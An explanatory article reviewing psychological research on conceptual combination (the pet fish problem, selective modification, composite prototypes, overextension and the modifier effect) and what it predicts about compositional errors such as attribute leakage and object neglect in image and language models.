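# What human conceptual combination research predicts about compositional failures in generative models

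## What is conceptual combination, and what counts as a failure of it in a model?

Conceptual combination is the mental process of making one new concept from two or more familiar ones. People do it when they understand phrases such as "peeled apple", "pet fish" or "zebra clam", including ones they have never met before. Psychologists have studied the process since the early 1980s, mostly to find out which properties a new concept keeps from its parts and where its other properties come from. Generative models, the AI systems that produce images or text on request, also handle combined concepts, but make recognisable mistakes. For example, a user who asks for a zebra and a clam may get a clam with stripes. We can use the human research to ask whether such mistakes resemble anything people do.

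In *On the Combinatorial Semantics of Noun Pairs*, Wisniewski and Gentner (1991) describe conceptual combination as accessing several concepts and working out how they fit together. They add that, in a broad sense, it is also involved in understanding a sentence or a whole story. Most of the experiments concern a noun with one or two words in front of it.

### Concepts and how people join them

Psychologists use "concept" to mean the information a person holds about a kind of thing. In *Concepts in human adults*, Hampton suggests that one could find the everyday concept of a cat by asking a sample of adults for everything they know about cats and keeping what most of them mention. Few such concepts have definitions. People disagree about borderline cases, and the properties they list often hold for only most members, as flying does for birds. They also consider some members more typical,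 meaning better examples of the category, than others. For example, larks are more typical birds than penguins. To explain these patterns, psychologists proposed that people store a prototype, a summary of the category's typical properties, each weighted by importance.

In a phrase like "zebra clam", the head "clam" names the kind of thing and the modifier "zebra" qualifies it. Reversing the words would name a kind of zebra instead. Hampton (1996), in *Conceptual combination*, separates modifier-head phrases like this from intersective ones like "red apple", whose category is roughly the overlap of red things and apples. But a criminal lawyer, in the usual sense, is a lawyer who works on criminal cases, and nothing is both a zebra and a clam, so the hearer of these phrases has to work out what the modifier contributes.

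One way to combine two nouns is a property interpretation, which transfers a property of the modifier to the head. Connell and Lynott (2011) give the example of a zebra clam as a clam with black and white stripes, and they point out that this reading reduces the zebra to its stripes. A relational interpretation links the two nouns by a relation and can leave both concepts whole, as in their example of an "octopus apartment", an apartment where an octopus lives. A hybrid interpretation combines the two kinds, so a zebra clam would be a creature that is half zebra and half clam.

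The principle of compositionality underlies all this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004), the meanings of an expression's parts, together with its structure, determine the meaning of the whole. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, one combines "the" with "kitten", then "sleeps" with "quietly", and then the two results. The main argument for the principle is that people understand endless new phrases the first time they hear them, and that someone who understands some phrases can usually understand others that rearrange the same words.

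Compositionality explains why "zebra clam", "clam zebra" and "a zebra and a clam" differ in meaning even though they share the same nouns, because their structures differ. It does not explain why a zebra clam has stripes rather than hooves. Working that out requires knowledge of zebras and clams, and sometimes of the situation. Hampton recounts an experiment in which readers took "trumpet olive" to mean a trumpet-shaped olive after a story about a woman who carves figures out of olives, but gave the phrase quite different meanings after other stories. Typicality adds another difficulty, because an apple with stripes is a better example of "striped apple" than of "apple" or "striped thing". We therefore cannot calculate how typical it is of the phrase from how typical it is of each part alone.

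### How the models work

A text-to-image model has two main components, a text encoder and an image generator. *Attend-and-Excite* (Chefer, Alaluf and colleagues, 2023) describes how they work in Stable Diffusion, an early public model. The text encoder splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Each vector also reflects other tokens in the prompt, so in "a yellow bowl and a blue cat" the vector for "cat" includes information from "blue". The image generator then starts from random noise and removes a little of it at a time, in 50 steps in this case. It works on a compressed version of the image, which a decoder then turns into pixels. The generator learned to do this by training on noisy images and their descriptions to predict the noise.

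The prompt's words influence the image through cross-attention. At every step, the generator divides the unfinished image into a grid of patches, for instance 16 by 16. For each patch, it gives every token a weight, and these weights add up to one. The larger the weight of "zebra" in a patch, the more information from "zebra" flows into it. A good picture of a zebra and a clam needs some patches where "zebra" has the most weight and others where "clam" does. The mechanism doesn't guarantee this, as Chefer and colleagues point out, and the picture will have no clam if "clam" gets too little weight in every patch.

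Later models have kept this division of labour but changed the components. *Follow the Flow* (Kaplan, Toker and colleagues, 2025) compared four models with three different main text encoders and found that some mistakes begin in the encoder, before image generation. Given "a standing zebra to the right of a city bus station", the model drew a zebra crossing because the words "bus station" had shifted the encoding of "zebra" towards its street sense.

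A language model has no picture to fill. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and it writes by choosing one, adding it to the text and repeating the procedure. Researchers can also read the probabilities directly. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave models short scenes, such as soup on a table while somebody turns on the stove, and compared the scores of a right and a wrong ending. These scores are logits, raw numbers that the model converts into probabilities. The difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities:

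logit(A) − logit(B) = ln [P(A) / P(B)]

A difference of zero means both endings are equally probable, and a difference of 2.3 means one is ten times as probable as the other. The same method works for concepts. For example, one can compare the probabilities of "striped" and "plain" after "A zebra clam is".

### Integration and binding

Computer scientists call a prompt compositional when it puts several concepts together. The word covers two tasks with nearly opposite demands. Integration means combining two concepts into one, as in "a zebra clam". Binding means keeping track of which attribute belongs to which object, as in "a red cube and a blue sphere". Many prompts require both. In the cube and sphere prompt, for example, red has to merge with the cube and stay off the sphere. Some authors use the word more widely. *Right Looks, Wrong Reasons* (Vatsa, Bharati and Singh, 2026) applies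 it to negation, counting and spatial relations, which are neither integration nor binding.

A clam with stripes is a good interpretation of "zebra clam" but an error for "a zebra and a clam", so we need the prompt as well as the image to judge whether the model failed. The verdicts below follow from the definitions.

| Picture | As an answer to "zebra clam" | As an answer to "a zebra and a clam" |
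|---|---|---|
| A striped clam, no zebra | Good (property interpretation) | Leakage, and the zebra is missing |
| A zebra beside a striped clam | Stripes in place, one animal too many | Leakage |
| A zebra beside a plain clam | No integration, unless the scene suggests a relation | Correct |
| A creature half zebra, half clam | Possible (hybrid interpretation) | Fused objects |
| A plain clam | The modifier has no effect | The zebra is missing |

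Fusion can even be the goal. *Blending Concepts with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes attempts to combine pairs of single-word prompts, such as "lion" and "cat", into one coherent image, so a lion next to a cat would have counted as a failure.

### The errors

Attribute leakage occurs when an attribute spreads to an object it does not belong to. *Training-Free Structured Diffusion Guidance for Compositional Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2022) contains a case much like the striped clam. In a picture of a bear and a bird, the word "bird" also had a high weight in the patches around the bear's mouth, and the bear came out with something like a beak. Leakage can also start from words that don't describe any object in the scene. *When Scene Text Hijacks the Scene* (2026) reports that words the user wanted only as lettering in the picture changed other parts of it.

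In an attribute swap, two objects exchange attributes, as when a user asks for a red cube and a blue sphere and gets a blue cube and a red sphere. A model can also omit an object that the user named. Chefer and colleagues call this "catastrophic neglect" and give an example in which Stable Diffusion drew the requested bowl but left out the blue cat. *TILT* (Dutta, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that when prompts named one animal and one object, a significant portion of the pictures from SDXL, a 2023 image model, contained only one of the two.

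Fused objects are two things that the model draws as one. Fusion often occurs with the other errors, and *Chain-of-Image Generation* (2025) groups them as "entity collapse", which happens when a prompt names several similar things with different attributes and the model merges them, misassigns their attributes, or gives one thing's attributes to all. *CCG Diffusion* (October 2026) still describes fusion and swaps as frequent when "and" joins two noun phrases that each have a modifier.

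Failures of integration are harder to spot, because the output may contain nothing false. An emergent property is true of the combination but not of either part alone. Hampton notes that people know pet birds can talk, which they could not work out from what they know about pets or birds. *Is a Peeled Apple Still Red?* (2025), which tests language models, mentions that a pet bird probably lives in a cage. A model that describes a pet bird only as tame and feathered has missed an emergent property. A model makes the opposite mistake when it keeps a cancelled property, one that a part has but the combination loses, as when it treats a peeled apple as red.

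### From a finding about people to a prediction about a model

If a model's concepts work like human ones, the model should handle phrases as people do, including making the same mistakes. A test of this needs two conditions that people treat differently and a quantity to measure in the model, such as the share of images that show a given feature or the gap between two logits. For example, if people read "zebra clam" as a striped clam, a model with human-like concepts should draw stripes on the clam far more often for "zebra clam" than for "a zebra and a clam". This prediction is an inference from Connell and Lynott's example, and they did not make it about any AI system. Most predictions of this kind are also inferences from human data, because few authors have published them.

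The control prompt matters because a model whose attributes leak everywhere would draw striped clams for both prompts. Anyone who tried only "zebra clam" would mistake this leakage for integration.

Shared correct answers are weak evidence that two systems work alike. In *GPT-4o reads the mind in the eyes*, Strachan, Pansardi and colleagues (2024) base what they call "the argument from error" on the fact that there are more ways to be wrong than to be right. A person and a model may both draw the red cube red for different reasons, but they are less likely to make the same odd mistake by coincidence.

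Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, made this idea into a measure called error consistency. Take two observers with accuracies p₁ and p₂ who work independently. By chance alone they will both be right or both be wrong on this share of the items:

c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

If each is right 90 per cent of the time, that is already 82 per cent. The measure therefore takes the agreement they actually show, c_obs, and counts only the part above chance:

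κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

A κ of zero means chance agreement and one means perfect agreement. Agreement on 91 per cent of the items would give a κ of 0.5. Geirhos and colleagues used κ to compare people with the image classifiers of the time. For line drawings, and for pictures of one object with the texture of another, κ between people and classifiers was close to zero, although the classifiers were very consistent with one another. They argue that shared errors are necessary but not sufficient for a shared strategy. Two minds could make the same mistakes by different steps, just as two sorting procedures can produce the same list.

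A model can outperform another on a task while responding less like people do. In the experiment with the soup and the stove, Studdiford and Lupyan found that people chose the right ending 71 per cent of the time. GPT-5.2 scored 87 per cent and DeepSeek-R1 90 per cent, but both matched human responses less closely than gemma-4-12b, a small open model that scored 61 per cent. Gemma's scores across problem categories correlated with human accuracy at 0.89. Likewise, an image model that never leaks an attribute may be a poor model of how people combine concepts, even if it is an excellent tool.

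It is also not enough for a model to show an effect in the same direction as people. In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 54 language models text versions of psychological tests. In one test, letters arrive one by one and the task is to report whether each matches the letter two places back. People and models both gave more false "match" answers to lures, letters that had occurred recently but at the wrong distance, than to ordinary non-matching letters. But the models also wrongly called 33 per cent of the ordinary non-matching letters matches, against 7 per cent for people. Similarly, it would not be enough for a model to give the clam stripes more often for "zebra clam" than for "a zebra and a clam". The model should also leave the clam plain for "a zebra and a clam" about as reliably as people would, and make its errors on the same phrases as people do.

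## Which properties does a combined concept take from its parts?

When people combine two concepts, the new concept keeps some properties of its parts and loses others. Most fish have scales and most pets have fur, but a pet fish has only the scales. Psychologists call this carryover of properties property inheritance. Research on it grew out of the narrower problem of predicting how typical something is of a combination from how typical it is of each part.

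### The pet fish problem

In ordinary set theory a thing either belongs to a set or doesn't. Fuzzy set theory, which Lotfi Zadeh introduced in 1965, allows degrees of membership between 0 and 1. This seems to suit concepts like "bird", which have better and worse examples. Its usual rule for "and" takes the lower of the two memberships, where μ stands for the degree of membership:

μ(A and B) = min[μ(A), μ(B)]

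Something that is a pet to degree 0.5 and a fish to degree 0.7 would therefore be a pet fish to degree 0.5.

In 1981 Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith pointed out that guppies break this rule, an example Aerts (2008) recounts in *Quantum Structure in Cognition*. A guppy is not a very typical pet or a very typical fish, but it is a very typical pet fish. The rule cannot produce this result, because the lower of two ratings cannot be higher than both. Averaging the ratings would not help, because an average never exceeds the higher one. The argument assumes that people use the same scale when they rate guppies as pets and as pet fish, and that "pet fish" simply means "both a pet and a fish". Medin and Shoben (1988) note in *Context and Structure in Conceptual Combination* that other researchers have questioned both assumptions.

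Many psychologists responded by combining the concepts instead of the numbers, an approach that Hampton also favours. In this approach, a person works out a prototype of a pet fish from what they know about pets and fish, and compares the guppy with it. If the new prototype is small and brightly coloured, a guppy can match it better than it matches the prototype of a fish or of a pet. The theory has to explain how people build the new prototype.

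### Selective modification

In *Combining Prototypes*, Smith, Osherson and colleagues (1988) proposed an answer for adjective-noun phrases such as "red apple". In their selective modification model, the prototype of an apple has dimensions such as colour, shape and texture, and each dimension has possible values, such as red, green and brown for colour. Each value has a number of votes, which reflect how often apples have it and how noticeable it is. Each dimension also has a weight, called its diagnosticity, which reflects how well it distinguishes apples from the things people contrast them with.

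To understand "red apple", a person selects the colour dimension of the apple prototype, moves all its votes to red and raises its diagnosticity. The rest of the prototype doesn't change, so a red apple inherits the shape and texture of apples in general. Smith and colleagues suggest that colour becomes more diagnostic because people are now distinguishing red apples from green apples, which differ only in colour, rather than apples from oranges, which differ in several ways.

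The model then calculates how typical an object is from its similarity to the prototype. It uses a rule by the psychologist Amos Tversky that rewards shared features and penalises features that only one side has:

Sim(P, I) = Σᵢ vᵢ [a × (shared votes) − b × (votes only in P) − c × (votes only in I)]

P is the prototype, I is the object, and the sum runs over the dimensions i, each with its diagnosticity vᵢ. The constants a, b and c set how much each kind of vote matters. Smith and colleagues set all three to one in their example, which uses these invented votes:

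| Dimension | Prototype of "apple" | Prototype of "red apple" | A particular red apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | red 25, green 5 (weight 1) | red 30 (weight 2) | red 30 |
| Shape | round 15, cylindrical 5 (weight 0.5) | unchanged | round 20 |
| Texture | smooth 25, rough 5 (weight 0.25) | unchanged | smooth 30 |

The red apple shares 25 colour votes with the prototype of "apple". The prototype has five green votes that the object lacks, and the object has five red votes that the prototype lacks. Treating shape and texture in the same way gives:

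Sim(apple, red apple) = 1 × (25 − 5 − 5) + 0.5 × (15 − 5 − 5) + 0.25 × (25 − 5 − 5) = 21.25

Against the prototype of "red apple", all 30 colour votes match and count double:

Sim("red apple", red apple) = 2 × (30 − 0 − 0) + 2.5 + 3.75 = 66.25

The same calculation for a brown apple, which differs from the red one only in colour, completes the picture.

| Object | As an "apple" | As a "red apple" | As a "brown apple" |
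|---|---|---|---|
| A red apple | 21.25 | 66.25 | −113.75 |
| A brown apple | −53.75 | −113.75 | 66.25 |

Each apple scores higher as an example of its own phrase ("red apple" or "brown apple") than as an example of "apple", so the model's scores break the fuzzy-set rule, as people's ratings do. The gain is larger for the brown apple (120 points) than for the red one (45 points) because brown is an unusual colour for apples. Smith and Osherson had already found both patterns in people's ratings. The model also explains why some faults matter more than others. A red apple with bumpy skin would score 2.5 as an apple, far above the brown one, because texture has less weight than colour.

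To test the model, Smith and colleagues asked 30 students to list properties of 15 fruits and another 30 to do the same for 15 vegetables. Each property got one vote for every student who listed it. The researchers then predicted how a third group would rate the items, from 0 to 10, as examples of categories like "vegetable" and "red vegetable". For the four vegetable categories with an adjective, the predictions and ratings had an average correlation of 0.88. Tomatoes, for instance, scored 6.40 as vegetables and 8.50 as red vegetables. The model did badly on "white fruit" and "long fruit", which the researchers attribute to having hardly any white or long fruits in their list. Two further experiments, which used only "red" and "round", gave average correlations of 0.94 and 0.81. These correlations slightly overstate the model's accuracy, because the researchers chose the constants and the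 size of the colour boost to fit the ratings.

When the list in the experiments included some fruits as well as vegetables, people's ratings for "red vegetable" also depended on how good an example of a vegetable each item was, even after the researchers controlled for how red it was. We would expect this if the phrase inherits the properties of the noun.

Smith and colleagues extended the model to adverbs by having each adverb multiply the votes for the adjective's value. "Very" multiplies them by more than one, "slightly" by a number between zero and one, and "non" by zero or less. The fit got worse as phrases got longer. For red and round vegetables, the average correlation was 0.90 without an adverb, 0.73 with one and 0.59 with two, as in "very slightly red vegetable".

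### Why changing one property changes others

The model assumes that an adjective like "red" changes only one dimension. Smith and colleagues themselves suspected this was too simple, since brownish apples are usually more shrivelled and less sweet than red ones. Medin and Shoben tested the assumption in the same year, using examples such as wooden and metal spoons.

The model implies that people who consider metal spoons more typical than wooden ones will also consider large metal spoons more typical than large wooden ones, because both kinds of spoon inherit the same votes for size. But the students in the experiment gave large wooden spoons an average rating of 7.14 and large metal spoons only 4.68. Small wooden spoons averaged 2.44 and small metal spoons 7.44. People know that wooden spoons are mostly for stirring and tend to be large, so the word "wooden" changes the expected size as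 well as the material. Medin and Shoben found violations of this kind for 19 of their 20 nouns.

They chose nouns and adjectives that had such connections, so the figure doesn't measure how common the problem is. Smith and colleagues also pointed out that people have seen plenty of wooden spoons. They may just remember that wooden spoons are large. If so, we would learn little from the result about how people combine concepts.

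In a second experiment, on the meaning of the adjectives themselves, Medin and Shoben asked students which two of three phrases were most similar, such as "white hair", "grey hair" and "black hair". For hair, 73 per cent chose white and grey, and 27 per cent chose grey and black. For clouds, 43 per cent chose white and grey, and 57 per cent chose grey and black. Their explanation is that hair turns grey and then white as people age, whereas grey and black clouds both mean a storm. A model that only moves votes between colours cannot represent these causes. It could make grey resemble white or black, but the resemblance would be the same for hair and clouds.

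The third experiment is harder to explain by memory, because it used things that people never see. Nearly all the students who judged frequency thought that at most one in a hundred bananas or boomerangs is straight. But a different group considered a straight banana a better banana (3.79 on a scale from 0 to 10) than a straight boomerang was a boomerang (1.14). A square cantaloupe scored 2.36 and a square basketball 0.21. People need a basketball to be round to play with it, but they don't need a melon to be round in the same way. Medin and Shoben call this the centrality of a property, and argue that it differs from both how common the property is and how useful it is for telling things apart.

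Adding links between dimensions, such as one from "wooden" to "large", might repair the selective modification model, but Medin and Shoben doubt that people could store all the links they would need. Many links also depend on the noun. For example, larger animals often live longer, but large dogs live shorter lives than small ones. Medin and Shoben think people probably work out such connections when they need them, partly by recalling examples. This makes the theory more realistic but harder to test, because its predictions then depend on everything a person knows about spoons or dogs.

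### Merging two prototypes

Selective modification treats the noun as a frame and the adjective as a change to it. This works less well for a phrase like "sports which are also games", where both parts are nouns with many properties. Hampton's composite prototype model from the 1980s deals with this case.

A person starts by pooling the properties of the two concepts. Each property has an importance for each concept, meaning how much it matters for deciding what belongs to that concept. Its importance for the combination is roughly the average of the two, and properties with too low an average drop out. As Hampton explains, the result then has to satisfy three constraints. A property that people consider necessary for either concept is necessary for the combination, and a property that they consider impossible for either is impossible for the combination. The combination also has to be coherent,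 so it cannot contain two properties that exclude each other.

Living in water is not important for pets in general, so averaging alone might weaken or remove this property in "pet fish". The necessity constraint keeps it because people regard it as essential to fish. Being warm and cuddly is typical of pets, but the impossibility constraint removes it because no fish is warm and cuddly. The model can therefore explain why some properties are cancelled without treating every property as equally open to change.

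Hampton tested these ideas in 1987 by asking people to list properties of pairs of concepts, such as sports and games, and of their conjunctions, such as sports that are games. People also rated how important each property was for defining each concept. A property's average importance for the two parts largely predicted its importance for the conjunction. If a property was necessary or impossible for one part, it was always necessary or impossible for the conjunction too. Jönsson and Hampton (2012) recall some of the examples in *The modifier effect in within-category induction*. People judged that weapons that are tools are dangerous and that sports that are games require physical exertion, but they did not think that pet birds fly south for the winter.

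In some pairs, one concept was dominant, so its properties had more influence on the conjunction regardless of word order. The dominant concepts also had more properties that people considered important. Even after accounting for the average, a property's importance in the conjunction depended on how strongly it conflicted with the other concept's properties. There was also some evidence that familiar conjunctions had emergent properties, which no rule for merging the two concepts' lists of properties can produce.

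Both models leave out much of what people know. Selective modification makes exact predictions for simple adjectives but doesn't predict which properties are essential. Hampton's model distinguishes essential properties from others, but it needs people to rate each property's importance and necessity. It can therefore describe how people merge concepts, but it doesn't explain why roundness is essential to a basketball.

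### Overextension

The two models also disagree about membership. Smith and colleagues limited their model to typicality. They thought that membership might depend on a core of defining features, which would follow ordinary logic, so that a red apple has to be both red and an apple. *Thinking Intuitively* argues instead that people don't separate the properties that make up a word's meaning from things they merely believe. In Hampton's model, membership depends on similarity to the composite prototype, just as typicality does. Something could then be similar enough to the composite to count as a "sport which is also a game" without being similar enough to a sport to count as a sport.

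In experiments from 1988, Hampton asked people whether various activities were sports and whether they were games. A week later he asked whether the same activities were sports which are also games. Many people who had denied that chess was a sport then accepted it as a game which is also a sport. This is overextension, which means judging something a member of "A that is also B" more readily than of A alone or of B alone.

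In Aerts's figures from these experiments, which leave out undecided people, everyone accepted the cuckoo as a bird and 57.5 per cent accepted it as a pet, but 84.2 per cent accepted it as both. By ordinary logic, the last figure could not exceed 57.5 per cent. Hampton reports that membership in a conjunction was generally close to the geometric mean of the two memberships, the square root of their product. For the cuckoo that would be √(1 × 0.575), or about 76 per cent, which is still lower than the observed figure. When the phrase contains "or", people can also accept an item less often than logic allows. Seventy per cent accepted an ashtray as a home furnishing and 30 per cent as furniture, but only 25 per cent accepted it as "home furnishings or furniture".

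Overextension could occur even if people were perfectly logical, because they forget what they said a week earlier and change their minds about borderline cases. In *Why Are Conjunctive Categories Overextended?*, Chater, Lyon and Myers (1990) worked out that if changes of mind were the only cause, people would make equal numbers of overextensions and underextensions. An underextension means accepting something as A and as B but rejecting it as both. The researchers then repeated Hampton's experiment with several variations, always with a week between the two sessions.

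| What people did in the second session | Overextensions | Underextensions |
|---|---|---|
| Rated membership and typicality together on one scale | 15.6% | 2.9% |
| Answered only yes or no | 12.0% | 3.1% |
| Chose from options that included "just a game" and "just a sport" | 10.0% | 3.4% |
| Judged the single categories again, after which the researchers applied logic to the answers | 5.4% | 4.2% |

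The last row is the control, which shows how many contradictions arise when people only change their minds. There the two kinds are about equally common, as the calculation predicted. In the other rows, overextensions are about three to five times as common as underextensions. The effect remained when people could answer "just a game", so they weren't simply accepting chess to give it credit for being a good game. The groups were small, with only eight people in the first and third rows. But Hampton found overextension again in 1997, when separate groups of students judged the single categories and the conjunctions, so earlier answers couldn't influence later ones. *Overextension in Verb Conjunctions* also reports a very strong effect for verbs.

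Chater and colleagues offered another explanation of overextension, the compensation hypothesis. They suggest that when several requirements apply at once, people look for the best fit and judge each requirement more leniently. Someone casting a play may want a tall, blond, handsome man with a Scottish accent and a good memory, and settle for a man of average height with sandy hair. If the hypothesis is right, people should become more lenient as requirements are added. To test this, the researchers asked people about three categories, such as food, plant and flavouring. There were 34 overextensions when people judged the three separately in the second session, 53 when they judged two of the three together, and 117 when they judged all three together. Underextensions did not increase.

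This result fits the compensation hypothesis well, but an averaging model might also produce it. One failed requirement makes up half of the average when there are two requirements, but only a third when there are three. Chater and colleagues regard their hypothesis as compatible with Hampton's model. The two accounts differ more over what people are doing. In Hampton's model, people build a new concept and compare the item with it, whereas under the compensation hypothesis they may keep the original concepts and only relax their standards.

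People also overextended some categories much more than others. In judgements combining "bird", "pet" and "predator", they overextended "pet" 22 times and "bird" never. Chater and colleagues suggest that "bird" is stable because people usually see being a bird as all or nothing. But they found the same stability for "luxury", which has no such sharp boundary, so the explanation is incomplete.

Word order also made some difference. Hampton found that the noun in the relative clause had more influence than the head noun, so "sports which are also games" depends more on being a game than "games which are also sports" does. Chater and colleagues found a similar tendency, but in their yes-or-no experiment it was too small to rule out chance. They also confirmed that a true guppy effect is rare for membership, with only 3 per cent of responses placing an item more firmly in the conjunction than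 in both of its parts.

### The modifier effect

A combination can also inherit a typical property of its noun, but with people less sure of it than they are for the noun alone. Connolly and colleagues reported in 2007 that people considered "Penguins live in cold climates" more likely to be true than "Solitary penguins live in cold climates", although being solitary has no obvious connection with climate. This drop in confidence when a noun has a modifier is called the modifier effect.

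Jönsson and Hampton repeated the experiment with 29 students and the same 40 properties. Each student rated sentences from 1 (very unlikely) to 10 (very likely) and saw only one version of each. Their averages were close to the original ones:

| Sentence type | Example | Connolly and colleagues | Jönsson and Hampton |
|---|---|---|---|
| No modifier | Ducks have webbed feet | 8.36 | 8.31 |
| Typical modifier | Quacking ducks have webbed feet | 7.71 | 7.51 |
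| Unusual modifier | Baby ducks have webbed feet | 6.91 | 6.59 |
| Two unusual modifiers | Baby Peruvian ducks have webbed feet | 6.48 | 6.27 |

In its simple form, selective modification predicts no drop, because "baby" and "Peruvian" should not change the votes for feet. Connolly and colleagues concluded that people do not assume that a combination has the typical properties of its noun. Jönsson and Hampton disagree. They found that properties people rated higher for the plain noun also tended to get higher ratings when the noun had an unusual modifier, with correlations of 0.41 for one modifier and 0.42 for two. These correlations are moderate, but the ratings had an estimated reliability of only 0.6, so even a perfect underlying match would have given a correlation of about 0.6.

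In a second experiment, 40 students saw the plain and modified sentences side by side and judged which was more likely to be true. Most answers were "equally likely", even with unusual modifiers (62 per cent with one and 60 per cent with two). When students chose between the sentences in the unusual-modifier cases, they chose the plain one more than nine times out of ten. The average ratings therefore drop because people judge the property less likely in a minority of cases, while in most cases they pass it on unchanged.

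The students then explained their choices. When they had preferred the plain sentence, 45 per cent of the explanations were about why the modifier was mentioned. One student reasoned that all penguins are flightless, so it is arbitrary to single out the flightless ones. Another 19 per cent used background knowledge, for example that acrylic parkas are not very warm, and 14 per cent expressed uncertainty, for example about whether Brazil might have black doves. Hardly anyone gave uncertainty as a reason when the modifier was typical. People's explanations of their own judgements may be wrong, and some of these students admitted that they could just as well have answered "equally likely".

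Jönsson and Hampton propose that people first assume that the property carries over, then look for reasons to doubt it. They ask whether anyone would sensibly say the sentence, then whether they know anything relevant, and finally whether the combination is too unfamiliar. The researchers present this account as tentative, but it fits the findings better than the two older models do. Both of those models can produce a drop if we treat their weights as a measure of how likely a property seems. In one, giving more weight to one property leaves less for the others. In the other, averaging "zebra" with "Namibian" reduces the weight of the zebra's speed. But neither explains why "Namibian zebras" should weaken the property more than "striped zebras". Jönsson and Hampton suggest that unusual modifiers make the combination less similar to the plain noun, or less familiar, and they leave open which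 matters more.

Connolly and colleagues could reply that people first combine the bare meanings and then add typical properties by reasoning. Jönsson and Hampton accept that their results also fit this view, and philosophers still dispute whether prototypes combine at all. The pattern of the ratings matters more for predicting behaviour than the order of the steps.

### What a system with human-like concepts should do

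The following predictions about AI systems are inferences from the human findings, and none of these psychologists made them. They apply most directly to language models, because nearly all the evidence comes from people's judgements about words.

A human-like system should keep a concept's necessary properties even when they are atypical of the other concept. For example, it should say that a pet fish lives in water, although most pets don't, and it should not call it cuddly. Its confidence in necessary properties may still fall slightly. Jönsson and Hampton mention a later study in which, without a supporting context, the modifier effect was as strong for "jungle ravens are birds" as for "jungle ravens are black". A test should therefore check which properties the system keeps, without requiring its ratings to stay the same.

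An unusual modifier should make a noun's typical properties somewhat less likely. In Jönsson and Hampton's study, a typical modifier lowered a property's likelihood rating by 0.8 points out of 10, and an unusual one lowered it by 1.7. A system that rates webbed feet as equally likely for ducks and for baby Peruvian ducks would resemble the selective modification model more than it resembles people. The properties should also keep roughly the same order from most to least likely. When the sentences with and without the modifier are presented together, the system should usually rate them as equally likely.

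When a modifier changes one property, a generative model should adjust others that depend on it. Its output should describe a wooden spoon as larger than a metal one, and grey as closer to white for hair but closer to black for clouds. An image model should draw a brown apple as more wrinkled than a red one. Familiar phrases like these are weak evidence of this ability, though, because the training data may include many descriptions of wooden spoons. Unfamiliar phrases, such as "straight boomerang" and "straight banana", would better test whether the model can infer which properties depend on others.

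Finally, the system should overextend conjunctions. It should sometimes accept chess as a sport which is also a game while denying that it is a sport, and do so more often when a conjunction has three categories than when it has two. To separate this from random inconsistency, testers would also have to ask about each single category twice, as Chater and colleagues did with people, and compare overextensions with underextensions. A system that always followed logic would fail this test, even though its answers would be better than people's. A system that overextended "bird" as freely as "pet" would also fail, because people stretch some categories much more than others.

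## Do language models pass properties on as people do?

In the human experiments, which properties a combination inherits often depends on typicality. A language model therefore needs roughly human typicality rankings within single categories before it can combine categories as people do.

### Typicality

In *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?*, Misra, Ettinger and Rayz (2021) tested this on early models such as BERT and GPT-2. They used 565 items from a 1975 study by the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, in which 209 people rated how well the items exemplified ten categories, including birds and furniture. For each item, they measured the probability a model gave to the category word, such as "bird" after "A robin is a". If these probabilities follow human typicality ratings, they should be higher for robins than for penguins.

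The probabilities rose with typicality, but their correlations with the human ratings were only 0.24 to 0.41. Some of the smaller models did little better than a program that only counts sequences of up to five words, so part of the agreement probably came from common phrases. Every model also showed a smaller gap between typical and atypical items than people did.

*How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025) describes a later test in Italian with narrower categories, such as "dog" rather than "animal". For each category, the researchers checked whether a model gave a higher probability to the example people thought of most readily or the one they thought of least readily. The models did better when the two examples differed greatly in how readily people thought of them, so they had picked up some of the category's internal structure. They did worse on categories for which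 people had named many examples.

### From a category to its members

If a robin can fly and a wug is a kind of robin, a wug should be able to fly. *COMPS* (Misra, Rayz and Ettinger, 2022) tested 22 models on this kind of inheritance. It used minimal pairs, sentences that differ only in the part under test, such as "A robin can fly" and "A penguin can fly". A model is right if it gives "can fly" a higher probability after "A robin" than after "A penguin", so guessing would score 50 per cent.

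The researchers made 49,280 such pairs from 521 concepts and 3,645 properties. Models did well when the two concepts had little in common, such as a bear and a bottle for the property "can breathe". They did much worse when the concepts were similar, such as a walrus and a shark for the property "is a mammal". The best score with similar concepts was 76 per cent, by GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model. The worst model scored 71 per cent when the concepts were paired at random.

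Two further tests used made-up words and covered only animals. In one, the model read that a wug is a robin and had to attribute flying to the wug. In the other, it also read that a dax is a penguin, and had to attribute flying to the wug but not the dax.

| What the model reads before "can fly" | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Only the name of a known animal | 67.1% |
| A wug is a robin | 68.9% |
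| A dax is a penguin, then a wug is a robin | 59.2% |
| A wug is a robin, then a dax is a penguin | 47.2% |

The second row overstates how well the models passed properties on. When a model had wrongly preferred "A penguin can fly" or a similar sentence, it still got the matching wug sentence right 41 per cent of the time. It can't have inferred those answers from the known animals' properties, because it had got those properties wrong.

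The last row is at chance on average, but some models scored far below it. Even on properties it had got right for the known animals, GPT-J scored up to 26 points below chance, and in the two families of left-to-right models, performance fell more in the larger models. Guessing would not produce such low scores. These models assigned the property to whichever made-up name was closer to the end. This seems to be a failure of binding more than of inheritance, since the model correctly identified that robins fly but did not match the robin to its made-up name.

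Misra and colleagues did not test people and note that the extra sentence might distract them too, so the study does not show that the models' mistakes were unlike human ones. The models are also several generations old. A follow-up, *Experimental Contexts Can Facilitate Robust Semantic Property Inference in Language Models* (Misra, Ettinger and Mahowald, 2024), gave models instructions and worked examples first, much as an experimenter would with people. This helped, but after a slight change to the task some models relied on superficial cues instead of meaning.

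An error that people make offers a better comparison with language models. In 1998, the psychologist Steven Sloman found that people who learned that all birds have some new property were more confident that robins have it than that penguins do, even though they agreed that penguins are birds. Logically, both conclusions are equally certain. Sloman concluded that people may be judging how similar the two categories are rather than checking whether one contains the other.

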